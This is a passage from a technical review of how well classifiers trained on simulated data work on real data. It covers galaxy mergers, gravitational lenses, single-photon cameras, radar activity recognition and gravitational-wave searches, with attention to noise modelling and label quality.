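Ćiprijanović and colleagues ran a simpler comparison, in which only the sky noise differed between the "pristine" and noisy images. The images showed 2,233 galaxies at a redshift of 2, when the universe was about a quarter of its present age. The galaxies came from Illustris, which simulates a large volume of space and provides a wider variety of galaxies than 23 staged mergers.

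The network trained on pristine images classified almost every noisy image as a non-merger. The network trained on noisy images also lost accuracy when tested on the other kind, from 76% on noisy images to 56% on pristine ones, but it mistook most non-mergers for mergers. It recognized 98% of the mergers and, by the reported figures, only about one in ten non-mergers.

Accuracy doesn't show how these two failures differ, but the area under the curve (AUC) does. AUC is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen merger a higher score than a randomly chosen non-merger, so guessing gives 0.5. The pristine-trained network had an AUC of 0.53 on noisy images. Its scores contained almost no information about mergers, so no cut-off would have separated mergers from non-mergers well. The noise-trained network had an AUC of 0.79 on pristine images, close to its 0.82 on noisy ones. It still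 ranked the galaxies fairly well, but nearly all their scores had moved above the cut-off. Resetting the cut-off with a small number of labelled images would probably have recovered much of the lost accuracy.

The results in the unfamiliar domain were also unstable. Ćiprijanović and colleagues trained ten networks of each type on reshuffled data, and their accuracy on familiar images varied by only about three percentage points. But on pristine images, another version of the noise-trained network scored 74%, 18 points higher than the main one. Networks with similar accuracy on their own kind of data can perform quite differently on another, so a single cross-domain score should be read with some caution. Bottrell and colleagues reported medians to guard against this variation.

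The experiments show that the type of error depends on what the simulator left out. Classifiers trained on images without neighbours found too many pairs, while those trained without noise found too few mergers. A classifier trained on the harder images also does not always work as well on easier ones. Switching to easier images did not reduce performance in the 2019 test, which removed only the neighbours and kept noise at about the same level, but performance fell by 20 points in the 2020 test, which removed all the noise.

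### Later tests of image quality

A larger experiment supports this reading. In *The effect of image quality on galaxy merger identification with deep learning*, Bickley, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) used a modified RealSim to imitate five surveys, from Sloan to the planned ten-year images of the Rubin Observatory. By their figures, the Rubin images will have about 33 times less sky noise than Sloan's. They took 1,627 post-mergers and as many matched non-mergers, made 20 images of each galaxy for each survey, and tested each of five networks on all five surveys. They also kept all images of a galaxy on the same side of the training split, which avoids the weakness in the 2019 design.

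The network trained on Rubin-quality images classified the vast majority of Sloan-quality images as non-mergers, just as the pristine-trained network had done with noisy ones. The Sloan-trained network made the opposite error and classified nearly half of the non-mergers in Rubin-quality images as post-mergers. Bickley and colleagues attribute both errors to poor calibration. A network learns how bright a merger's faint tails should look in images like those it was trained on. Ordinary galaxies in deeper images also show faint, uneven outskirts at that brightness, and the tails of real mergers in shallower images fall below it.

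Retraining can fix the calibration, but it can't restore tails lost in the noise. The network trained on images like those of the Canada-France Imaging Survey found 84% of post-mergers there, but 14 percentage points fewer in images like those of DECaLS, a survey with nearly twice the noise and a wider blur. A network trained on DECaLS-quality images found 83%. Most of the loss in recognized post-mergers therefore came from calibration. On Sloan-quality images, by contrast, even the network trained on them reached only 78% accuracy, and at the largest distances its mergers and non-mergers looked alike to the eye.

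Reducing noise stopped improving accuracy beyond a certain point. Accuracy was 87% at both Canada-France and Rubin image quality, although Rubin's has about a tenth of the noise. Bickley and colleagues suggest that some mergers look undisturbed in images from any camera. Their experiment did not include a noise-free set, and all its skies were synthetic because the Rubin images don't exist yet. It therefore confirms the result about noise but does not test the one about neighbours.

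Noise can also change which galaxies a study covers. *Probabilistic redshift estimation of undetected galaxies from multi-band background light maps* (2026) uses a network to estimate the distances of galaxies too faint to detect individually. When the simulated noise was higher than in training, more galaxies went undetected, so the undetected population no longer matched the one the network was trained on. The network also estimates the noise level, which astronomers can measure independently in real images, so a disagreement between the two values reveals a mismatch without any labels.

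Inserting objects into survey images doesn't improve every score. In *Lens Modeling and Cosmological Inference from an Impure Sample* (2026), networks that measured gravitational lenses, in which one galaxy bends the light of another behind it, performed best when the training images left out the simulated survey background. This counts against insertion only if every network was tested on the same realistic images. Otherwise, it may just mean that lenses are easier to measure in uncluttered images.

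### What later studies took from the experiment

Brown, Exarchakis and colleagues (2026) interpret the 2019 results differently in *Beyond classification*. They estimate the mass ratio and age of mergers from simulated images, with noise from adapted RealSim code but without real backgrounds. They justify leaving out dust by comparing their images to the semi-realistic dust set, which they describe as good training material for fully realistic data. However, networks trained on that set scored 56.2% on fully realistic data. The 79.6% from stellar maps does support leaving out dust, but those maps had real skies and neighbours. Brown and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept, so the omission matters less for their comparison of methods than it would for a search of real images.

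Other recent studies do use real backgrounds. *Performance of morphological classifiers for galaxy mergers* (2026) uses simulated galaxies set into real images from the Hyper Suprime-Cam survey, and *Classifying merger stages with adaptive deep learning and cosmological hydrodynamical simulations* (2025) does the same with images from the James Webb Space Telescope. But both avoid patches of sky with certain catalogued objects near the centre. The first excludes patches with bright or nearby objects within 21 arcseconds of the centre. Its smallest images are about 22 arcseconds wide, so no such object can appear in them.

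Faint background galaxies and any neighbours from the simulation remain in these images, and they may be enough to teach a network that a second object is not always a companion. The 87.1% in the 2019 experiment, however, came from images made under a looser rule, which kept only the centre of the inserted galaxy clear of other objects. A bright star or an unrelated spiral could still appear right beside it, as in a real survey.

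## Do such classifiers work on real telescope data?

Simulation-trained classifiers do better than chance on real survey images. For galaxy mergers, we can't measure exactly how much better, because nobody knows for certain which real galaxies are merging. In *Identifying Galaxy Mergers in Observations and Simulations with Deep Learning* (2019), Pearson, Wang and colleagues trained one network on simulated galaxies and another of the same design on real ones, then tested each on both kinds of image.

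The real images came from the Sloan survey and their labels from Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers classify galaxies by eye. More than 40% of volunteers had called each of the 3,003 mergers a merger, and astronomers had then rechecked these galaxies. For each of the 3,003 non-mergers, fewer than 20% of volunteers had chosen "merger". The simulated galaxies came from EAGLE, a simulation of a large volume of space, and were labelled mergers if they were within 100 million years of the moment when two galaxies became one. Pearson and colleagues dimmed and blurred these galaxies to match Sloan images and inserted them into real Sloan sky, so the noise and the unrelated neighbours were real.

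| Training images | Test images | Accuracy | Mergers recognized | Non-mergers recognized | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 91.5% | 92.0% | 91.0% | 0.97 |
| Simulated | Simulated | 65.2% | 63.2% | 67.2% | 0.79 |
| Simulated | Real | 64.6% | 46.7% | 82.5% | 0.66 |
| Real | Simulated | 53.0% | 38.7% | 67.3% | 0.50 |

The simulation-trained network was not very accurate on either simulated or real images. Its accuracy differed by only 0.6 percentage points between the two, but its AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.66. The 65.2% accuracy has a standard error of about 2.4 points because it comes from only 402 test images. The team also treated six views of each simulated galaxy as separate galaxies, so views of the same galaxy could appear in both the training and test sets.

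The balance of errors on real images depended on how the team prepared the training images. When the team used a linear brightness scale instead of Sloan's non-linear one, accuracy on real images stayed at about 64%, but the network recognized 68% of mergers and 60% of non-mergers.

### Wrong simulations or wrong labels?

These results could mean that the simulated images differ from real ones in ways that affect the classifiers, or that the human labels are a poor guide to which galaxies are merging.

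The labels are selective because volunteers notice conspicuous mergers, whereas EAGLE's records include every merger above a set mass ratio, however it looks. About 54% of the catalogued real mergers involve galaxies of similar mass, compared with 34% of the simulated ones. Pearson and colleagues examined a sample of the simulated mergers that the network trained on real images had missed, and nearly half appeared to be a single galaxy. A volunteer would probably have labelled those non-mergers too. Some of the 526 real "non-mergers" that the network trained on simulations classified as mergers could be mergers that the volunteers missed.

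But mergers missing from the catalogue can't explain most of the disagreement. Even if all 526 were real mergers, accuracy would rise only to 73%, because the network also missed 1,600 catalogued mergers. About 79% of those the team inspected clearly showed two interacting galaxies. Pearson and colleagues suggest that the network treated the companions as chance neighbours. It apparently never learned to distinguish the two, since it often made the opposite mistake on simulated images, where 43 of its 66 false alarms contained a chance neighbour.

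The labels are also unlikely to explain the AUC of 0.50 in the reverse test. If the catalogue merely lacked subtle mergers, a network trained on it should still have ranked the obvious simulated mergers above the non-mergers, giving an AUC above 0.5. Instead, the network tended to classify simulated galaxies that appeared nearby as mergers and those that appeared distant as non-mergers. Pearson and colleagues suspect this happened because they enlarged the nearest galaxies by interpolation, which may have created false structure. Many of the simulated galaxies also came from earlier cosmic times, when galaxies were smaller, so some were up to two times too small for their apparent distance. Adding real sky noise to the simulated images could not fix either problem.

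So both readings are partly right, and the experiment can't say how much each contributes.

### What human labels do to a measured gap

Margalef-Bentabol, Wang and colleagues (2024) state in *Galaxy merger challenge* that true labels for real mergers do not exist. A merger can take billions of years, and astronomers see only one moment of it. Even when spectra confirm that two galaxies are neighbours, they may fly past each other without merging. After a merger, only one galaxy is left to measure. Without true labels, the accuracy that researchers report for real mergers is agreement with human judgement.

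Random labelling errors make the gap look larger. If a classifier is right with probability a, and the labels are wrong with an independent probability e, the two agree with probability

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If the true accuracy a is 80% and the label error rate e is 10%, the measured accuracy is 74%, so the sim-to-real gap appears six points too large. This assumes that the network's errors are independent of the labelers' errors, which is unlikely in practice. People and networks both miss faint mergers, and every merger that both miss is counted as a correct classification.

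Testing only on obvious real mergers makes the gap between simulated and real performance look smaller. Suppose half of all mergers are obvious, and a classifier finds 90% of the obvious ones and 40% of the subtle ones, both in simulation and in reality. It finds 65% overall in each, so the true gap is zero. On a catalogue of obvious real mergers, however, it finds 90%, so the measured gap is −25 points. Now suppose that on the real sky it finds only 65% of the obvious mergers and 25% of the subtle ones, or 45% overall. The true gap is 20 points, but the classifier finds 65% of the mergers in the catalogue, so the measured gap is zero. A measured gap as small as Pearson and colleagues' 0.6 points is therefore compatible with a large loss of performance.

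Margalef-Bentabol and colleagues provide data on how much the choice of labels matters. They compared five neural networks and a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), all trained on galaxies from the IllustrisTNG simulation. The images imitated the blur and sky of the Hyper Suprime-Cam survey. The team then tested each method on unseen IllustrisTNG galaxies, on galaxies from a second simulation (Horizon-AGN), and on real survey images labeled by eye. The table gives the AUC in each test.

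| Method | Same simulation | Second simulation | Real, clear mergers against clear non-mergers | Real, clear mergers against disturbed galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Swin | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Zoobot | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| CNN1 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| CNN2 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| CNN3 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

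The methods' AUC was 0.10 to 0.22 lower on the second simulation, where the true labels are known. They found 12% to 47% of its mergers, compared with 67% to 82% in the simulation they were trained on. The team made both sets of images in a similar way, so most of this drop probably comes from differences between the two simulations' galaxies.

Moving to clearly labelled real images changed the AUC by no more than 0.04, and three of the six methods improved. The more likely explanation is that the real test was easier, because its 1,243 mergers and 1,095 non-mergers were the clear cases from a sample of about 124,000 galaxies. Another possibility is that IllustrisTNG resembles the real universe more closely than it resembles Horizon-AGN.

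The last column replaces the clear non-mergers with 868 galaxies that look disturbed but that people did not class as major mergers. Zoobot's accuracy falls from 74.1% to 63.7%. Its gap is therefore either 3.6 or 14.0 percentage points, depending on which real galaxies represent the non-mergers. (Zoobot had also previously learned from volunteers' descriptions of real galaxies in other surveys, so this is not a strict zero-shot test.)

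The methods all had accuracies between 69% and 76% on the clearly labelled galaxies, but their estimates of the share of merging galaxies in the full survey sample differed by more than a factor of ten. Similar accuracy on easy cases is evidently a poor guide to how classifiers will label other galaxies.

### How much do depth and resolution matter?

The five-survey experiment by Bickley and colleagues avoids the label problem because every galaxy in it was simulated. A survey's depth is the magnitude of the faintest object it can reliably detect, and a difference of 2.5 magnitudes is a factor of ten in brightness.

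Accuracy rose by nine points between Sloan and Canada-France image quality, as the depth improved from 22.7 to 25.0 magnitudes and the blur halved from 1.4 to 0.69 arcseconds. Because both changed at once, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Accuracy didn't rise further at Rubin quality, where the depth improved by another 2.5 magnitudes but the blur stayed the same. Extra depth therefore seems to stop helping at about 25 magnitudes, at least for recent mergers with a mass ratio above 1:10.

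Bickley and colleagues think depth is a more important limit than blur in the poorer surveys, because mergers usually cause disturbances at least several kiloparsecs across, which is larger than the blur. This argument is weaker at the greatest distance they simulated, where a blur of 1.4 arcseconds corresponds to about 5.6 kiloparsecs.

An experiment by Pearson and colleagues supports their view. They retrained their simulation network on images with some of the processing steps left out. With no processing, accuracy was 87.6%. Adding only real Sloan noise lowered it to just 86.6%, because the galaxies had not been dimmed and were far brighter than the noise. With every step included, accuracy was 65.2%. Leaving out only the noise raised it by about 13 points, to 77.8%. Leaving out only the blur raised it by about 3 points, to 67.9%, a difference small enough to be chance.

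Readers of published scores also need to distinguish image quality from real-world performance. Bickley and colleagues tabulate earlier results under the heading "completeness". Four of these, all from networks trained on IllustrisTNG galaxies, lie between 0.78 and 0.84. The 0.78 appears to be Zoobot's 77.7% accuracy on simulated images. Zoobot's actual completeness, the share of mergers it found, was 74% on those images and 59% on the clearly labelled real ones. Bickley and colleagues compare the 0.84 with their own simulated results. In the table, they do not specify which images produced the 0.80 and 0.81, or present any of the four scores as a test on real telescope images. Two higher scores, 0.86 and 0.88, come from networks trained on volunteers' labels of real galaxies, so they measure agreement with human labels.

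Mergers are also rare, so most of the galaxies a network selects may be false positives. In the balanced test set at Canada-France quality, the network correctly classified 84% of post-mergers and 89% of other galaxies, so 89% of its post-merger classifications were correct. If only 5% of galaxies were post-mergers, that share would fall to about 29%. Bickley and colleagues recommend checking the candidates by eye, but this brings back the human preference for conspicuous mergers. Their networks already tended to miss mergers between galaxies of very different mass, and they warn that visual checks probably make this bias worse.

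### Gravitational lenses

Gravitational lenses are easier to verify than mergers, because a spectrum can reveal light from a second, more distant galaxy. In *LenNet*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a network that detects and locates lenses in large survey images. For training, they took real images from the Kilo-Degree Survey, chose a massive galaxy in each, and added a simulated arc of light around it, blurred to match that part of the image. The noise, neighbouring objects and lensing galaxy were therefore real.

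The network nevertheless performed much worse on real lenses. The table gives the share of lenses it found, the share of its detections that were correct, and the harmonic mean of the two, F1. The second row is calculated from the reported counts of 93 lenses found out of 201 and 13 false detections.

| Test images | Real lenses used for fine-tuning | Lenses found | Detections correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
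| Simulated | None | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |
| Real | None | 46% | 88% | 61% |
| Real | 200 | 84.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Real | 360 | 82.9% | 97.1% | 89.5% |

F1 fell by 36 points, even though Liu and colleagues used a lower confidence cut-off on the real images, which should have helped the network find more lenses. The observation model can't be the main cause, because nearly everything in the training images was real. The simulated arcs may look wrong, or the training set may contain the wrong mixture of lenses.

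Fine-tuning on 200 real examples recovered most of the loss. Fine-tuning on 360 appeared to help further, but the evidence is weak because the team had only 401 real examples, which left 41 for testing. The reported percentages correspond to finding 34 of those 41, with one false detection. Part of the improvement from fine-tuning may also come from adding an equal number of images without a lens, since the original training used only images that contained one.

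The labels are also uncertain, because most of the "real lenses" are unconfirmed candidates from earlier searches, at least some of which used neural networks. Fine-tuning may have taught LenNet to recognize what those searches tended to select rather than what real lenses look like. Only a test on independently confirmed lenses could show which it learned.

False detections would also be a problem in a full search. Before fine-tuning, the network produced 13 in 402 images. The survey's 1,006 square degrees would fill about 1.3 million such images, so at the same rate the network would produce about 42,000 false detections. A stricter cut-off would reduce that number but would miss still more lenses.

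### Comparing images without labels

Researchers can also look for a mismatch without labels. Zhou, Radev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging simulations and observations*, trained a network on images of about 450,000 real Sloan galaxies to compress each image into 512 numbers and rebuild it from them. They then used the network to compress images from six galaxy simulations, two from IllustrisTNG and four from the NIHAO project. The simulated images included dust, average Sloan blur and matched noise levels.

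Next, they trained classifiers to tell from the 512 numbers which simulation an image came from, and applied these to real galaxies. A classifier should be fairly sure of its answer when a real galaxy closely resembles one of the simulations, and undecided when it resembles none. Zhou and colleagues measured indecision with the score

Σⱼ [pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]^0.1

where pⱼ is the probability given to simulation j. The score is 0 for complete certainty, about 1.7 for an even split between two simulations and about 4.9 for an even split among all six. They set the limit so that 5% of simulated test images would exceed it.

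With their preferred classifier, 45% of real galaxies exceeded the limit, compared with 29% and 58% for two others. Adding noise and blur at the right strength clearly did not make the simulated images interchangeable with real ones, but the size of the mismatch depended heavily on the classifier. Bickley and colleagues cite an earlier comparison, based on a different kind of learned representation, that found a 70% overlap between real nearby galaxies and IllustrisTNG.

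A weakness of the score is that it can be high for a real galaxy midway between two simulations. Zhou and colleagues report that most of the galaxies they excluded had probabilities of 40% to 60% for one IllustrisTNG version or one NIHAO version. Some of these galaxies may have been reasonably similar to both.

To find out which visual features mattered, the team measured how much each of the 512 numbers influenced a classifier's answer, then varied the most influential ones and rebuilt the images. The simulations differed mainly in colour and structure. Galaxies from the NIHAO version that best matched the real images were redder and clumpier, while those from IllustrisTNG were bluer and smoother. Knowing this could help the simulations' developers, but it doesn't explain why so many real galaxies fell outside all six.

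Inaccurate physics is only one possible reason. Zhou and colleagues placed every simulated galaxy at a redshift of 0.109, but the real ones ranged from 0.005 to 0.395, so many real galaxies appeared larger or smaller than any simulated one. The simulated images also had no background stars or galaxies, and the simulated and real samples covered different ranges of mass and star formation. Repeating the comparison with simulated galaxies at the full range of distances, as they propose, would show how much of the 45% comes from using a single redshift.

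## How closely must simulated noise resemble the real noise?

For a strong signal, simulated noise with roughly the right average level can be enough. For a faint signal, or a search that must produce almost no false alarms, the structure of the noise matters too. The clearest evidence comes from outside galaxy research, in experiments on real recordings whose labels are certain because researchers photographed a printed digit, recorded a volunteer doing lunges in front of a radar, or added a simulated signal to real detector noise. Wrong labels can't explain a drop in performance in these experiments.

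### A camera that counts single photons

*A 3D Simulator for Passive SPAD Imaging* (Mergaert, Zou and colleagues, 2026) simulates a camera that works in near-darkness. Each pixel in its 64 by 48 grid is a single-photon avalanche diode (SPAD), in which one photon can trigger a surge of electrons large enough to detect. An image records the number of detections in each pixel during one millisecond.

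Some detections are false. A surge can start without any photon, which engineers call a dark count, and a surge in one pixel can trigger another next door, which they call crosstalk. The observation model starts with the average detection rate r in pixel u:

r(u) = m(u) [F ∫ (η(λ)/E(λ)) P(u, λ) dλ + d(u)]

Here P(u, λ) is the power of the light reaching the pixel at wavelength λ, after blurring. Dividing by E(λ), the energy of one photon, converts this power into photons per second, and η(λ) is the probability of detecting each one. F is the light-sensitive fraction of the pixel's area, which is 10% for this camera. The dark-count rate d(u) adds to the contribution from light, and m(u) is 0 for disabled pixels and 1 for all others. The simulator then draws a random count for an exposure of length Δt:

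N(u) ~ Poisson[r(u)Δt]

Finally, each of these detections has a 2% chance of causing one extra detection in a randomly chosen adjacent pixel.

Dark-count rates differ from pixel to pixel, and the team drew them from a distribution fitted to measurements of the real sensor. The rates average 959 counts per second, or about one false detection per pixel in every image. In dimmer light, fewer photons arrive but the dark-count rate stays the same.

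For the main test, the team recorded 64 printed digits with the real camera at three light levels. They rendered 59,936 other digits in a virtual copy of the scene and trained a separate network for each light level and noise model, keeping the scenes, network design and training procedure the same. The table shows how many of the 64 digits each network classified correctly.

| Noise model used in training | Simulated, 0.15 lux | Real, 0.15 lux | Real, 0.40 lux | Real, 1.85 lux |
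|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 61 | 60 | 62 | 62 |
| No crosstalk | 61 | 56 | 59 | 58 |
| Same dark-count rate in every pixel | 61 | 47 | 61 | 60 |
| Photon counting noise only | 61 | 24 | 44 | 55 |
| No dark counts | 61 | 21 | 40 | 55 |

In the dimmest light, all five networks did equally well in simulation, but their scores on real digits ranged from 21 to 60. At 1.85 lux, even the worst network classified 55 real digits correctly.

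The third row uses a uniform dark-count rate, which has the right average but no differences between pixels, so it shows their effects separately. At 0.40 lux, this simplification lowered the score by only one digit, whereas leaving out dark counts lowered it by 22. At 0.15 lux, including the correct average raised the score from 21 to 47, and including the differences between pixels raised it to 60, so the same simplification lowered the score by 13 digits.

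The team's rescaling of the images may have contributed. They divided each image by its own highest count before classification. If every pixel had the average dark-count rate, dark counts alone would typically give a highest count of about 6. A single pixel with ten times that rate would record about 10, making the rest of the rescaled image about 40% dimmer. However, the team masked the worst pixels and didn't test this explanation.

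Simulated tests could not have revealed the failures, because each network's test images used the same noise model as its training images. The team also adapted VisionSIM, a simulator that leaves out dark counts and crosstalk. At 0.15 lux, the network trained on VisionSIM images correctly classified all 64 simulated digits, the best simulated score at that light level, but only 25 real ones.

With only 64 digits, small differences could be due to chance. At 0.15 lux, one network got 60 digits right and another got 56. Even if the better network got the same 56 right plus four more, a two-sided sign test would give a one-in-eight probability of a difference this large by chance. For 60 against 47, the probability is below 1% however the errors overlap.

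VisionSIM's noise is practically identical to photon counting noise alone, so comparing the two networks gives a rough idea of how much luck in training affects the scores. Their real scores differed by one digit at each of the dimmer light levels, but at 1.85 lux they were 60 and 55. The differences in the last column of the table are therefore weak evidence about which parts of the noise model matter in brighter light.

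The brightest images were easy to classify even though the simulated noise matched the real noise least closely at that light level. Mergaert and colleagues compared histograms of real and simulated pixel counts in separate recordings of a fan. At 1.85 lux, about 13% of the pixels would need a different count for the histograms to agree, compared with 2% to 3% at the dimmer levels. The classifiers could tolerate more mismatch in brighter light because the digits stood out more clearly.

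Simulated tests with the full noise model predicted one real failure. The team trained other networks to label every pixel with the object it showed, and scored the overlap with the correct labels on a scale of 0 to 100. At 5 lux, the scores were 94 on simulated scenes and 93 on real ones. When one object partly hid another, which never happened in the training scenes, the scores fell to 52 on simulated scenes and 54 on real ones. The real test included only two such recordings, but the networks made similar mistakes on simulated and real scenes.

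### When a rough noise level is enough

In *HybridSim*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated millimetre-wave radar echoes from moving people and found that simple noise at a rough level closed most of the sim-to-real gap. The raw signal can be converted into a map of how much energy returns from each distance and at each speed. A classifier must then distinguish eight activities, such as walking with and without swinging arms.

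The team fitted their simulator to real recordings of one person in one room. They trained the classifier only on simulated echoes from a second person and tested it on the corresponding real recordings. Without added noise, its accuracy was 72.79%.

Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the signal's average strength, which the researchers describe as a coarse estimate from the data, raised accuracy to 90.51%. Letting the simulator learn the noise level from real recordings raised it only to 92.07%. This 1.6-point gain is small compared with the variation between people, since the full system scored 97.02% on a third person. Both kinds of noise were plain Gaussian, so the comparison tests the effect of a better noise level but not of a better noise structure.

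The radar's processing may explain why Gaussian noise worked so well. Each cell of a radar map combines many raw samples, and the sum of many independent errors is nearly Gaussian even if the individual errors are not.

Xiong and colleagues also added the same fixed noise to echoes from two earlier simulators, and the resulting classifiers reached only 54.22% and 30.68%. The main difference between the simulators must therefore have been in the echoes themselves, not the noise level.

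Simulating a nuisance factor poorly can lower accuracy more than omitting it, as happened with reflections from the walls and floor. Leaving out these indirect reflections lowered accuracy from 92.07% to 88.96%, but replacing them with a simple ray-tracing model lowered it to 41.6%. Xiong and colleagues attribute the larger drop to strong false reflections, which arose because the model's fixed reflection strengths did not suit the room. Misplaced noise was also worse than no noise in the earlier two-feature example, though by a much smaller margin.

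### Rare bursts in gravitational-wave data

Searching for gravitational waves requires a much closer match between simulated and real noise. These waves are tiny distortions of space, produced for instance when two black holes spiral together, and the two LIGO detectors in the United States record them along with much stronger noise. A classifier must decide whether a stretch of data contains a signal or only noise. Researchers can add simulated signals to real noise at known times, so they know which ones a search has missed.

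Real detector noise differs from steady Gaussian noise in two main ways. Its strength at each frequency drifts over time, and it contains glitches, which are short bursts from the instrument or its surroundings. Some glitches have unknown causes and look much like short signals.

*MLGWSC-1* (Schäfer, Zelenka and colleagues, 2022) describes a challenge that compared searches on four month-long datasets. The first had Gaussian noise with a fixed, known frequency spectrum. The second used spectra measured from real data, and the third also changed the spectrum between segments and included more complex signals. The fourth placed the third's mix of signals in real LIGO noise.

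Four of the six entries relied mainly on machine learning. The main standard search, PyCBC, uses matched filtering, which compares the data with a large bank of precomputed signals. It also checks whether each candidate has the expected shape and whether its timing and strength are consistent across the two detectors. The other standard search, cWB, looks for excess energy that appears in both detectors.

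Schäfer and colleagues scored each search by its sensitive distance, roughly how far away it can detect black hole mergers at a given rate of false alarms. At one false alarm a month, the best machine-learning search reached 95% of PyCBC's distance in the simplest Gaussian noise. In real noise, the best reached 70%. The number of detectable mergers grows with volume, so a search with 70% of PyCBC's distance detects about a third as many mergers.

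These percentages do not measure a sim-to-real gap, because they come from different networks and all four machine-learning entries had trained on real noise, so the simulated noise was unfamiliar to them. The third and fourth datasets allow a better comparison because they differ only in their noise. The table gives sensitive distances in megaparsecs (one megaparsec is 3.26 million light-years).

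| Search | Simulated noise, 100 false alarms a month | Real noise, 100 a month | Simulated noise, 1 a month | Real noise, 1 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyCBC (standard) | 1,734 | 1,722 | 1,577 | 1,544 |
| cWB (standard) | 1,462 | 1,407 | 1,252 | 1,229 |
| Virgo-AUTh (learned) | 1,647 | 1,609 | 1,241 | 1,092 |
| TPI FSU Jena (learned) | 1,728 | 258 | 1,488 | 0 |
| MFCNN (learned) | 885 | 1,269 | 356 | 650 |
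| CNN-Coinc (learned) | 620 | 961 | 402 | 0 |

The standard searches lost little in real noise. Virgo-AUTh, a learned search, lost 2% of its sensitive distance at 100 false alarms a month and 12% at one a month. TPI FSU Jena, the best learned search in simulated noise, failed almost completely in real noise even though it had trained on it. Training on real noise evidently does not guarantee that a network will learn to handle it. Schäfer and colleagues suspect that TPI FSU Jena's simpler network could not represent the glitches.

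The Virgo-AUTh team also tried training on simulated noise. They report that a network trained on real noise worked well on all three simulated datasets, while one trained on the second simulated dataset worked well on the other two but less well on real noise. They give no figures, but this comparison is the challenge's most direct evidence on which noise to train with. The second dataset already matched the real noise's strength at each frequency, so the difference must come from finer structure, such as glitches.

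An invented example shows why glitches matter most when false alarms must be rare. Suppose a search measures the loudness of the data ten times a second, or about 26 million times a month. In Gaussian noise, a threshold of 5.4 standard deviations allows about one false alarm a month. Now suppose that one measurement in 10,000 falls on a glitch, where the standard deviation is ten times as large. The overall standard deviation rises by only 0.5%, but the threshold has to rise to about 34 of the original standard deviations to keep the same false alarm rate. Since a gravitational wave's amplitude is inversely proportional to distance, the search can reach only about a sixth as far. If false alarms were acceptable in 1% of measurements, the threshold would be about 2.3 with or without glitches.

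A search can avoid most of this loss if it can recognize glitches, but a network cannot learn to recognize them from Gaussian noise. *Survey of Novel Deep Learning Architectures for Denoising Gravitational-wave Signals* (2026) describes a denoising network trained only on examples with simulated Gaussian noise. On real noise from one detector, almost all its highest-scoring false alarms contained glitches. The network had removed the Gaussian noise around each glitch but left the glitch largely intact. A real search would reject some of these false alarms by checking a second detector.

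### Later searches trained on real noise

The Virgo-AUTh team later developed a search called AResGW, described in *Deep Residual Networks for Gravitational Wave Detection* (Nousi, Koloniari and colleagues, 2022). They trained it on simulated signals added to 12 days of real noise. On the challenge's fourth dataset, its sensitive distance exceeded PyCBC's at every false-alarm rate they tested, down to one a month.

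Handling drift in the noise required a change to the network as well as real training data. Nousi and colleagues compared three ways of rescaling the input on one day of test data. With two common methods, the sensitive distance fell to zero when they allowed only a few false alarms a day. With a method that adapts the rescaling to each stretch of data, the network still detected signals at the lowest false-alarm rate they could test.

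The victory over PyCBC needs qualifying. PyCBC's bank of signals left out some effects of the black holes' spins, and according to *Robustness of Sensitivity Evaluations for Gravitational Wave Detection Algorithms* (2025), its settings were not optimized for the masses in the test. In *Identifying and Mitigating Machine Learning Biases for the Gravitational Wave Detection Problem*, Nagarajan and Messenger (2025) doubt that the missing spin effects made much difference and object mainly to the measure itself.

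The challenge's formula weights each detected signal by its chirp mass (a combination of the two black holes' masses) to the power 5/2, so a merger with twice the chirp mass counts 5.7 times as much. AResGW processes one second of data at a time, which cuts off part of the longer signals from lighter black holes. Nagarajan and Messenger argue that this biases it towards heavy systems, which the formula also favours.

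Sage's developers also trained their search on real noise. On the fourth dataset, at one false alarm a month, Sage found 11.2% more signals than PyCBC and 48.3% more than AResGW. These figures imply that PyCBC found about a third more signals than AResGW, even though PyCBC had a shorter sensitive distance.

Nagarajan and Messenger found that leaving glitches in the training data helped Sage reject glitches it had not seen before. In some runs, they also reshaped the training noise to match spectra from the test month. A real search could do the same, since measuring the spectrum does not require knowing where the signals are. But Sage also reads longer stretches of data and has a different network, so its results can't be attributed to the training noise alone.

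*New Gravitational Wave Discoveries Enabled by Machine Learning* (2024) reports that an improved version of AResGW, a learned search, made 42 detections in real observations within the range of masses it was trained for. Of these, 34 were already in published catalogues and 8 were new candidates. The search also detected the first gravitational wave ever observed, which came from an earlier observing run than its training noise, so what it had learned carried over to somewhat different noise. No independent label confirms whether the new candidates are real signals, so they can't be used to measure how often the search is wrong.

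If glitches appear only in the examples without a signal, a network trained on real noise could learn that a glitch means no signal is present. *CoBiTS* (2025) avoids this by adding simulated signals at random to both quiet stretches and stretches with glitches.

Real glitches of a particular kind may be scarce, and synthetic ones can supplement them. *Time-Domain Synthesis of Gravitational-Wave Detector Glitches using Class-Conditional Derivative Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) describes an earlier generator that learned to produce one type of glitch from examples extracted from detector data. Synthetic glitches do not replace a test on real noise, however. *Deep Learning Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2026) tests its network entirely on Gaussian noise with synthetic glitches and acknowledges that the network still needs to be tested on real noise.

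### When does structure matter?

Matching the average noise level is most likely to be enough when the signal is well above the noise and no single error is very serious, as with the radar classifier and the camera at 0.40 lux. The structure of the noise matters when the signal is so faint that differences between pixels can obscure it, as with the camera at 0.15 lux. It also matters when part of the noise resembles one of the classes, as glitches resemble signals, especially if one mistake in millions is too many.

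Researchers can sometimes use recorded noise instead of modeling this structure. The gravitational-wave teams added simulated signals to recorded detector noise, and the merger studies inserted simulated galaxies into real images of the sky. A camera simulator still has to generate photon counting noise and crosstalk, but its dark counts could come from real images taken with the lens covered.

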